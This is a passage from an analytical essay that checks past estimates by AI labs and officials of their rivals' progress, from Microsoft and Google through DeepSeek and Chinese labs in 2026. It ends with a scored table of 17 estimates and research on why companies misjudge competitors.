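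Within six months of the deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Scott's estimate of Google's lead had therefore helped secure funding for a model that reduced that lead. This makes the estimate hard to judge, because nobody knows how far behind Microsoft would have been if his email had sounded less worried.

### The right threat from a different company

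In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", according to the email, which the software developer Willison (2026) posted after the trial. That August, Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Altman thought that a release by OpenAI would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new companies to raise money.

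Altman was right about the threat. Less than five months later, Meta released LLaMA to researchers, and it soon leaked. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and by March 2023 hobbyists were running LLaMA models on laptops. Stability released its own language models in April, but they were weak. Altman had correctly estimated how soon a competitor could release such a model, but he had named Stability rather than Meta. OpenAI didn't release the small model he had proposed, and after GPT-2 it published no open-weight language model until August 2025.

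Altman had unusually little reason to distort this private estimate. He wasn't asking the board for money, and he described his commercial motive in terms he probably wouldn't have used in public.

### ChatGPT and Google's code red

Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT. It demonstrated LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, but by late 2022 the public could try it only in restricted demonstrations. CNBC reported that employees asked at a meeting that December whether Google had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, replied that Google had similar technology but a company of its size would suffer more than a smaller one if its chatbot gave people false information.

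Their reply defended a decision that staff were criticising, so it may not reflect what they thought before ChatGPT came out. If it does, Google believed it had roughly matched OpenAI's technology, and its main mistake was to underestimate how many people would use an unreliable chatbot. OpenAI made the same mistake. It called ChatGPT a "research preview", and two of its board members learned of the launch from Twitter. Around the end of January, Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people.

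Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and Pichai warned that it could threaten the future of Search, as Goldman (2025) recalls. There are two judgements to check, one about Google's business and one about OpenAI's models.

The fear for Google's search business was excessive, at least for the first two years. Google's revenue from search and related advertising rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. Google's response to the code red may have helped, so the rise doesn't prove there was no threat. But a product quickly replacing Google Search should have slowed the growth more than this.

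Google probably wasn't worried enough about OpenAI's models. When Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, using a small version of LaMDA, reviewers found it weaker than ChatGPT. Pichai said that Google had more capable models and would soon upgrade Bard. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week before Bard opened. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so when Google's managers were studying ChatGPT in December, OpenAI already had a much better model that they couldn't test. Google didn't offer the public a model comparable to GPT-4 until February 2024.

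### Two bad forecasts from 2023

In spring 2023 Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google, wrote an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. He thought open models were about to overtake both companies. SemiAnalysis published the memo in May, and it became famous as a Google document, though it was one employee's opinion. In July, Hassabis said he disagreed with its conclusions.

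Sernau's main evidence was a chart showing how quickly open models had improved after LLaMA's release. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model that researchers had made by training LLaMA on users' conversations with ChatGPT, scored 92% of ChatGPT's mark, just behind Bard's 93%. GPT-4 graded the answers to only 80 questions, and Vicuna's creators called the test "fun and non-scientific". In May 2023, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its confident style well but closed little of the gap in ability.

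Sernau overestimated the open models, which he thought were already a threat. The first one widely considered a match for GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, about 31 times as many as Vicuna, and few hobbyists could run it. His longer-term argument looks better, because the best open models were about four months behind in 2026, according to Epoch AI's average.

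The other forecast was about Google's next model, Gemini. Hassabis told WIRED in June 2023 that it would be more capable than the technology behind ChatGPT. He was promoting his own company's product, but outsiders made stronger claims. In August, SemiAnalysis predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold by the end of the year, under a headline about Gemini "smashing" GPT-4. Altman publicly mocked the analysis as Google's own marketing.

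Google announced Gemini Ultra in December and reported that it had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4. The two scores came from different methods. Gemini had written out its reasoning 32 times for each question, while GPT-4 had answered after seeing five examples. Google's technical report also compared the models with the same method:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
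|---|---|---|
| 32 reasoned attempts | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Gemini Ultra was about as good as a model that OpenAI had finished training 16 months earlier, with each winning one comparison, so anyone who had expected it to be far better had overestimated Google. SemiAnalysis had good information about Google's chips, but it wrongly assumed that having a large supply of them meant having a good model.

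### Altman's two memos about Gemini 3

By late 2025 OpenAI was the worried company. In November Altman warned staff in a memo that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds" and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit", according to The Decoder, citing The Information. According to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman*, he also told them that OpenAI was "catching up fast", which came close to admitting that Google had passed it.

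One reason for concern was Google's success at pre-training, which Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* connects with Altman's memo. OpenAI had probably cut back on pre-training for GPT-5, so if Google was still getting large gains from it, OpenAI had neglected something that worked.

Altman declared the "code red" in a second memo, on 1 December, telling teams to put ChatGPT first, according to DW. The Decoder's *Altman memo* reports that OpenAI planned to release a new reasoning model as early as the following week, and that Altman said it was ahead of Gemini 3 in internal tests.

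Both estimates were good. Epoch AI's index supports the first memo, since it put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of OpenAI's best released model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the second memo, and it scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Altman had reasons to exaggerate, since in November he wanted staff to work harder and in December he probably wanted to reassure them. But he could also check his estimates, because Gemini 3 was on sale and OpenAI could run the same tests on it and on its own new model. None of the earlier estimates rested on such a direct comparison.

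Altman said he had overestimated a competitor's effect on OpenAI's business. Google made a similar mistake in its code red three years earlier, when it correctly saw that a rival had a strong product but expected it to do more damage than it did. Altman may also have focused on the wrong competitor, since by April 2026 OpenAI was explaining to investors why it was ahead of Anthropic.

### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

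Anthropic made the boldest recent claim to a lead over American rivals. A draft announcement that it accidentally exposed in March 2026 described Claude Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cybersecurity. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model in April as a "step change" in capabilities, but gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing because it considered models of this class too dangerous for general release.

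After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, some people argued that Mythos Preview wasn't noticeably better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* tests that claim by combining cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The models came out within weeks of each other, so Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity was roughly four months of progress.

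The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had both models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

| Model | When AISI reported the result | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Someone who compared GPT-5.5 with the April result would conclude that OpenAI had caught up in about a month, but a comparison with the May result would show Anthropic's model succeeding twice as often. Epoch AI thinks that confusion between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training, explains part of the disagreement about Mythos. Epoch's data include an "early" version from inside Anthropic and a much stronger "April" version. The Glasswing organisations received the April version, so it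 is the right one for judging what Anthropic had given its partners.

Even the gap between six successes and three is weak evidence, because each model made only ten attempts. If two equally good models had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, luck would split the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Epoch AI's index uses more tests, so it is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead.

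Anthropic was probably right that it was ahead, and its lead over the models it could test in March was large. But OpenAI must already have had GPT-5.5, or something close to it, when Anthropic was preparing its announcement, and GPT-5.5 closed much of the gap before the end of April.

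## How well have American labs judged Chinese ones?

Court cases have revealed little about what American executives privately think of Chinese labs. The record consists mostly of speeches, interviews and essays, many of them meant to influence US policy. But outsiders can check estimates of Chinese labs more easily than estimates of OpenAI or Google, because Chinese developers have released many of their best models as open weights and published detailed papers on how they built them.

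### Before DeepSeek

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had led a government commission on AI, put the lead at two or three years. Some Chinese executives gave similar estimates, including Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, who said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were possibly two years behind.

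All of them overstated the American lead. If Raimondo had been right, Chinese labs would have needed until about the end of 2025 to reach the American level of December 2023, when the best model was a version of GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out in December 2024, within 13 months of her remark. Epoch AI gives it a score of 133.1, comfortably above the original GPT-4's 126.0.

Schmidt said in a television interview on 15 December 2024 that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up in the previous six months. He gave as an example DeepSeek, which most Americans had not yet heard of. The company had released a preview of a reasoning model in November, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview.

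### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. It had trained V3 on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with American limits on chip sales to China. DeepSeek's technical report gave the cost of training, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

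| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The report stated that the total left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

Outsiders could check whether DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 in 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours was plausible. DeepSeek said it used 14.8 trillion tokens, which at six operations per active parameter per token comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. H800s running at their full 16-bit speed could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in that time, so DeepSeek needed about 35% of that speed, which is normal for a large training run. It also did much of the arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers, so the claim did not require extraordinary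 engineering or a secret stock of chips. However, this check depends on the number of tokens, which nobody outside DeepSeek can verify.

V3 attracted little public attention. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by using reinforcement learning to train V3 to reason. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later DeepSeek's free app was at the top of Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Many news reports compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on AI.

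News reports compared the $5.6 million cost of one training run for DeepSeek's V3 with the billions spent by whole companies. A few days later, Amodei explained in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* why that comparison was wrong. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compared with V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost between five and nine times as much to train as V3, which is an impressive difference but far smaller than the ratios in the news.

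### The 50,000 chips

Some Americans suspected that DeepSeek had far more chips than it admitted. On 23 January Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't discuss them because of American export controls. Amodei had also said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, but corrected himself in a footnote to his essay. SemiAnalysis had reported 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s.

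This difference matters because the United States had never allowed sales of H100s to China. It had allowed H800s until October 2023, and H20s were still legal when Amodei wrote. A company with 50,000 H100s would have had to smuggle them in, but one with the mixed stock could have bought most of it legally. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls, and nobody has publicly confirmed how many chips DeepSeek had.

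DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s for V3, about 4% of the 50,000 chips it reportedly had. Both numbers could be true, because final training runs usually use a small part of a lab's computing power. Amodei estimated that the 50,000 chips cost around $1 billion and guessed that the leading American companies had two or three times as many. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs.

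DeepSeek answered some of these questions in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. It reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s, and acknowledged that it had used older A100 chips for early experiments. Amodei had written that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", which was right if DeepSeek's figure is accurate. The paper did not establish how many chips DeepSeek owned.

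### How far behind was DeepSeek?

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had made a model close to American ones "7-10 months older", for much less money. He got the age gap by comparing training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before. The two models' release dates were six months apart.

*Anthropic CEO*, a post on the AI website Hugging Face, argues that Amodei confused two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the first in June 2024 and a better one under the same name in October, and the post argues that the version he praised for coding was the newer one. This weakens his claim that V3 was still clearly behind a much older model. Epoch AI scored V3 slightly higher than the June version, at 133.1 to 130, though the difference is within the margin of error. His estimate of 7 to 10 months is reasonably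 accurate as the age of the American model that V3 had matched.

Amodei also argued that V3's low cost was not unusual. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about fourfold each year. He also thought V3 was as good as the American models would have been with half the training budget. Together, these estimates imply that a lab working a year later should have been able to train V3 for an eighth of what the American models cost. By this reasoning, V3 was exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost $45 million, and slightly expensive if Sonnet had cost less.

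The conclusion depends heavily on Amodei's guess that costs fall fourfold a year. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. With that figure, the total reduction is 3.4-fold instead of eightfold and the expected cost is about $13 million. DeepSeek spent less than half that. Amodei had good reasons to think the old figure was too low, since it excluded hardware improvements and progress had probably sped up. But he was also defending his company and arguing for stricter export controls, and he did not publish Sonnet's exact cost.

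His essay has since been used as evidence that the panic was unfounded. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese progress. Her example is a "later analysis" suggesting that simple extrapolation could have predicted R1's performance. That analysis is Amodei's essay, which makes the argument about V3's cost, so her citation does not independently confirm his view.

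### Who was wrong about DeepSeek?

Investors seem to have made the largest mistake. They reacted as if cheaper training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Amodei called this reaction "baffling" because developers had always spent such savings on training better models. Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion less than six months later. Journalists who compared the cost of a training run with the cost of a company made a simpler error, which they could have avoided by reading the technical report.

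The labs were less surprised, though to varying degrees. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken notice of V3 a month before the panic. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, congratulated DeepSeek on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1. Altman wrote that OpenAI would keep making better models but admitted, against his company's interests, that it would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". Meta was more alarmed, according to The Information, which reported that the company had set up four teams to study how DeepSeek had done it.

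The labs' main misjudgement was probably how soon a Chinese company could build a strong reasoning model. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked but kept the method secret, and DeepSeek, which had fewer chips, released R1 four months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on the WeirdML programming benchmark, notes that R1 did not fully catch up. R1 also had less practical effect than the excitement implied. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work, unlike the Chinese models of 2026.

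### Estimates from 2026

The US government began publishing its own tests after the DeepSeek episode. In 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, unrelated to the non-profit CAIS) tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, describing DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months.

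In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but behind the leading American ones. Epoch AI scores it at 145.6, below OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.3 and came out almost seven months earlier.

Estimates in months became common in 2026. In January Demis Hassabis told CNBC that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind, closer than people had thought a year or two earlier. He added that Chinese labs had yet to show they could push beyond the frontier. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an article for the Asia Society, Graylin put the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. He did not explain how he arrived at either figure.

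The other estimates come from tests. CAISI (2026) measured how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that newer Chinese model with American ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers both models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the most recent figures.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Lag | What was compared |
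|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | January | "A matter of months" | Chinese and Western models, no method given |
| Graylin | Spring | 2–3 months | Chinese and American models, no method given |
| CAISI | May | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields |
| Epoch AI | May | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | The best open-weight and closed models, averaged since January |
| CAISI | July | About 6 months | GLM-5.2 and American models in four fields |
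| AISI | July | 4–7 months | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cybersecurity only |
| Epoch AI | September | About 7 months | Open-weight and closed models, judging photos of furniture assembly |
| Epoch AI | October | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity only |

Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. This made little difference in its May table, because the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, slightly higher than the best closed Chinese model listed, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. It matters more for older figures, such as the average lag of three months since January 2023 that Epoch reported in October 2025, because Meta made some of the best open models in that period. The rise from three months to four therefore doesn't show that Chinese labs were falling further behind.

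### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that one model has caught up with another. It recalculates its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model to have the higher score overall raises the lag from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points also equals about six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

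The choice of benchmarks matters even more. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI used benchmarks it chose in advance and found that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of CAISI's results show why both sides could find support for their claims.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
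|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs, non-public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity, partly estimated for V4) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

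V4 and every other leading model did well on the mathematics contest, so it can't reveal a gap between them. V4 did much worse on the two benchmarks with restricted access. Leaked answers can't fully explain the difference, because V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Chinese labs may have put less effort into training models for cybersecurity and long programming tasks.

CAISI combined the results into one score per model, much as Epoch AI's index does. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

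CAISI and Britain's AISI used different sets of tasks to test GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity, and both found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. They agreed even though CAISI might be expected to favour American models, since its minister had announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI also reported that DeepSeek had improved on price. In 2025 it found that an American model of similar ability was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the American comparison model on five of seven benchmarks.

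Private tests can also make Chinese models look worse than they are. *How far behind are open models?* points out that testers who want to keep their questions secret may use other companies' servers, which don't always run the models properly. CAISI avoided this problem by using its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of DeepSeek's published results.

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trailed American models varied widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI compared it overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Z.ai claimed that its model was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, which implies a lag of two months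 at most.

All these figures give the age of the American model that a Chinese one has matched, not the time Chinese labs will need to match the latest. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months did not predict how soon open models would make the same jumps.

The figures also leave out internal models, which is one reason Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese labs might also have very good private models, and that Americans were "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. His remark is a reason for caution but not evidence that such models exist.

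### Another surprise in July 2026

By mid-2026, American officials were again underestimating Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. It reports that China had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had expected. Donald Trump had recently said that "we're beating China by a lot".

Until Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese labs were 6 to 12 months behind. The model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end web development. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

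On a broader set of tests, K3 was close to the frontier but not level with it. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Artificial Analysis, which ranked K3 above GPT-5.5, then less than three months old, but below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

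In cybersecurity, however, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested K3 and found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. The people who declared the American lead gone had generalised from the tasks K3 did best, although its results on those tasks did show that the estimate of 6 to 12 months overstated the lead for some kinds of work.

### Did Chinese labs copy American models?

A Chinese lab can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training its model on an American model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using thousands of accounts to query Claude, and attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that after K3's release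 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

DeepSeek denied in its *Nature* paper that it had deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs. It said the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. R1's reasoning would have been hard to copy from o1 in any case, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. Chen's remark that DeepSeek had found some of the ideas independently is also credible because it came from OpenAI, the company that had complained.

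Graylin replies to the accusations more generally, arguing that most labs distil one another's models, and that researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, so copying can't explain most of China's progress. He also cites a case of borrowing in the other direction, in which Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, presented a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its own coding model. But the number of papers doesn't show that a particular model owes little to distillation, and Moonshot let people reuse K2.5, while Anthropic forbids the use it complained about.

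According to The Decoder, K3's weak cybersecurity results support the distillation accusation. A distilled model should do worse on the kinds of tasks its makers didn't ask the American model to do. However, a lab that trained its model honestly could get the same results if it had little computing power for cybersecurity.

If distillation matters as much as the accusers claim, the measured lag makes Chinese labs look more capable than they would be on their own. A lab that learns from its rival's released models can stay close behind for years without being able to overtake. An American developer worried about losing its lead should then expect a longer lag than the scores indicate. Someone defending a hospital's computers should still use the measured lag, because an attacker can use a distilled model just as well as an original one.

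Restrictions on the strongest American models may eventually show how much Chinese labs depend on distilling them. Labs can't easily distil a model that only approved customers can use, so if they rely heavily on distillation, their lag should grow as American companies restrict more models. Epoch AI's October estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag in cybersecurity is towards the top of the range AISI found in July, but the two organisations used different tests, so it is too early to say that the lag is growing.

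## How often are the estimates wrong, and in which direction?

Seventeen estimates of American and Chinese labs are specific enough to check against what happened later. The earliest is from 2017, when Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports this, citing the New Yorker.

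| Date | Who judged whom | Estimate | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman on China | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | No such project has come to light, and one official decided the claim was a sales pitch | Overestimate |
| January 2018 | Musk, then on OpenAI's board, on Google | OpenAI faced "certain failure" against it | OpenAI was ahead in language models by 2022 | Overestimate |
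| January 2018 | Microsoft executives on OpenAI | Its work didn't justify a subsidy | Microsoft later committed $13 billion | Underestimate |
| December 2018 | Musk, after leaving, on OpenAI | It needed billions a year immediately | It launched ChatGPT with less | Underestimate |
| 2019 | Microsoft's Scott on Google | It was "multiple years" ahead in scale | Microsoft announced the largest published language model eight months later | Overestimate |
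| 2020 | Altman on DeepMind | OpenAI was no match without many billions | OpenAI finished training GPT-4 within two years | Overestimate |
| October 2022 | Altman on makers of open models | One would soon release something like GPT-3 | Meta did so within five months | Roughly right |
| December 2022 | Google executives on OpenAI | Google had similar technology | OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 | Underestimate |
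| 2023 | Google's Sernau on open models | They were about to overtake Google and OpenAI | They took 16 months to match GPT-4 | Overestimate |
| December 2023 | Raimondo on China | A couple of years behind | DeepSeek passed the original GPT-4 within 13 months | Underestimate |
| May 2024 | Schmidt on China | Two or three years behind | He withdrew the estimate in December | Underestimate |
| January 2025 | Amodei on DeepSeek | It had matched American models 7–10 months older | Epoch AI's scores broadly agree | Roughly right |
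| November 2025 | Altman on Google | It had moved ahead | Epoch AI's scores agree | Roughly right |
| December 2025 | Altman on Google | OpenAI's next model would beat Gemini 3 | GPT-5.2 scored higher | Roughly right |
| January 2026 | Hassabis on Chinese labs | "A matter of months" behind | Most tests put the lag at 4–8 months | Roughly right |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic on its rivals | Mythos was well ahead of them in cybersecurity | It was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5 | Roughly right |
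| Mid-2026 | American AI leaders on Chinese labs | 6–12 months behind | Kimi K3 was closer on some tasks, though not in cybersecurity | Underestimate |

Five of the 17 were overestimates, six were underestimates and six were roughly right. The errors don't clearly lean in either direction, but small changes to the list would change that. Raimondo and Schmidt weren't running AI labs, and without them overestimates outnumber underestimates by five to four. Three forecasts (both of Musk's, and Altman's from 2020) applied only if OpenAI didn't get much more money. Leaving out only those three gives three overestimates and five underestimates. The table also omits two errors about business, Google's fear for its search revenue in 2022 and OpenAI's fear of Gemini 3 in 2025. Adding them would bring the overestimates to seven.

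A stronger pattern is that the later estimates were more accurate. Ten of the 11 made before 2025 were wrong, while five of the six made since were roughly right. One likely reason is that most of the later estimates were of models the speaker could test, whereas people like Musk were guessing what a rival's money and staff would eventually produce. The later estimates have also had less time to turn out wrong, and an estimate as vague as "a matter of months" is hard to disprove.

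### What the count leaves out

Only public estimates can be scored, and a striking error is more likely to become public than a correct estimate, such as a manager's accurate judgement that a competitor was three months behind. Suppose errors are five times as likely as correct estimates to become public. A lab that was wrong only 27% of the time would then appear to be wrong 65% of the time, which is the share in the table. The factor of five is invented, but the example shows that the table can't give the true error rate.

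How the estimates became public also matters. Eleven of the 17 were private at first, and six became public through court cases and five through leaks or reporters. Internal Tech Emails has collected more than 250 company documents from court filings, but a court releases only what bears on a particular dispute. Seven of the 17 estimates come from Altman and Musk, who ended up on opposite sides of a lawsuit, and none come from Chinese labs. A reader could therefore mistake Altman's habits for the industry's.

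Other estimates, such as those of Google Brain's and DeepSeek's chips and Anthropic's capacity, have no verdict because the facts are still secret.

The verdicts also don't account for how sure people were. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes overrating oneself, either in absolute terms or compared with others, from being too sure of an answer. Musk's "0%. Not 1%" left no room for error, so it would have been a poor estimate even if OpenAI had barely succeeded.

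A proper study would need a lab to record each estimate at the time, with a probability, and score them all later. It is unclear whether any lab has done this, or whether any outside researcher has studied AI labs' estimates systematically. Psychologists and business researchers have studied how people judge competitors in general, and their work offers explanations to test against the table.

### Why a company might underestimate a rival

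The simplest explanation is that companies don't think enough about their competitors. In *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis*, Zajac and Bazerman (1991) argued that managers have blind spots about competitors' decisions that depend on what other companies do. They used this to explain why industries build too much capacity, why so many new businesses fail and why companies overpay for acquisitions.

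Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested a related idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Players decided whether to enter a market that had room for only some of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If five more people entered than the market could hold, the entrants made nothing overall. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill at quizzes or puzzles in others. More people entered when skill counted, even though they expected the other entrants to lose money on average.

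These players were aware of their competitors. Their mistake was worst when they had volunteered knowing that the game would reward skill, because they overlooked that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect". AI labs may be especially prone to it, since they all recruit from the same small group of very able people. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had "the most talent dense team in the field", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He may have been right, but managers at DeepMind could easily have believed the same about their own team.

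A company may also discount a rival's product when it has decided not to sell a similar one itself, as Google had with LaMDA. An executive who made that decision can see ChatGPT as something the company could have launched already, and miss what the rival gains by launching, such as millions of users and a reason to improve the product quickly. Google underestimated how far OpenAI had got, although its worry about false answers was reasonable. In February 2023 its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake.

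### Easy tasks and hard ones

Neglect can't explain the overestimates, but a finding from psychology might explain both errors. People tend to think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse than others at hard ones. *Overconfidence and underconfidence* (Moore and Cain, 2007) attributes this to people having less information about others than about themselves. Their guesses about both stay too close to what they expected beforehand, but their guesses about others stay closer.

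Suppose someone expects a score of 5 out of 10 on any quiz. After taking one, they move their guess three-quarters of the way from 5 to the true score for themselves, but only halfway for other people. If everyone gets 9, they guess 8 for themselves and 7 for the others, so they think they did better. If everyone gets 1, they guess 2 for themselves and 3 for the others, so they think they did worse.

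The effect changes how people compete. In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then had them choose which to compete on for a prize. Of these, 107 (67%) chose the easy quiz. Participants had foreseen most of this crowding, guessing that 59% would choose it. Those who chose the easy quiz had average expected winnings of $2.52, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the hard one, and 74 of the 107 would have done better by switching. On average, participants overrated themselves against the others by 0.30 points on the easy quiz and underrated themselves by 0.12 points on the hard one.

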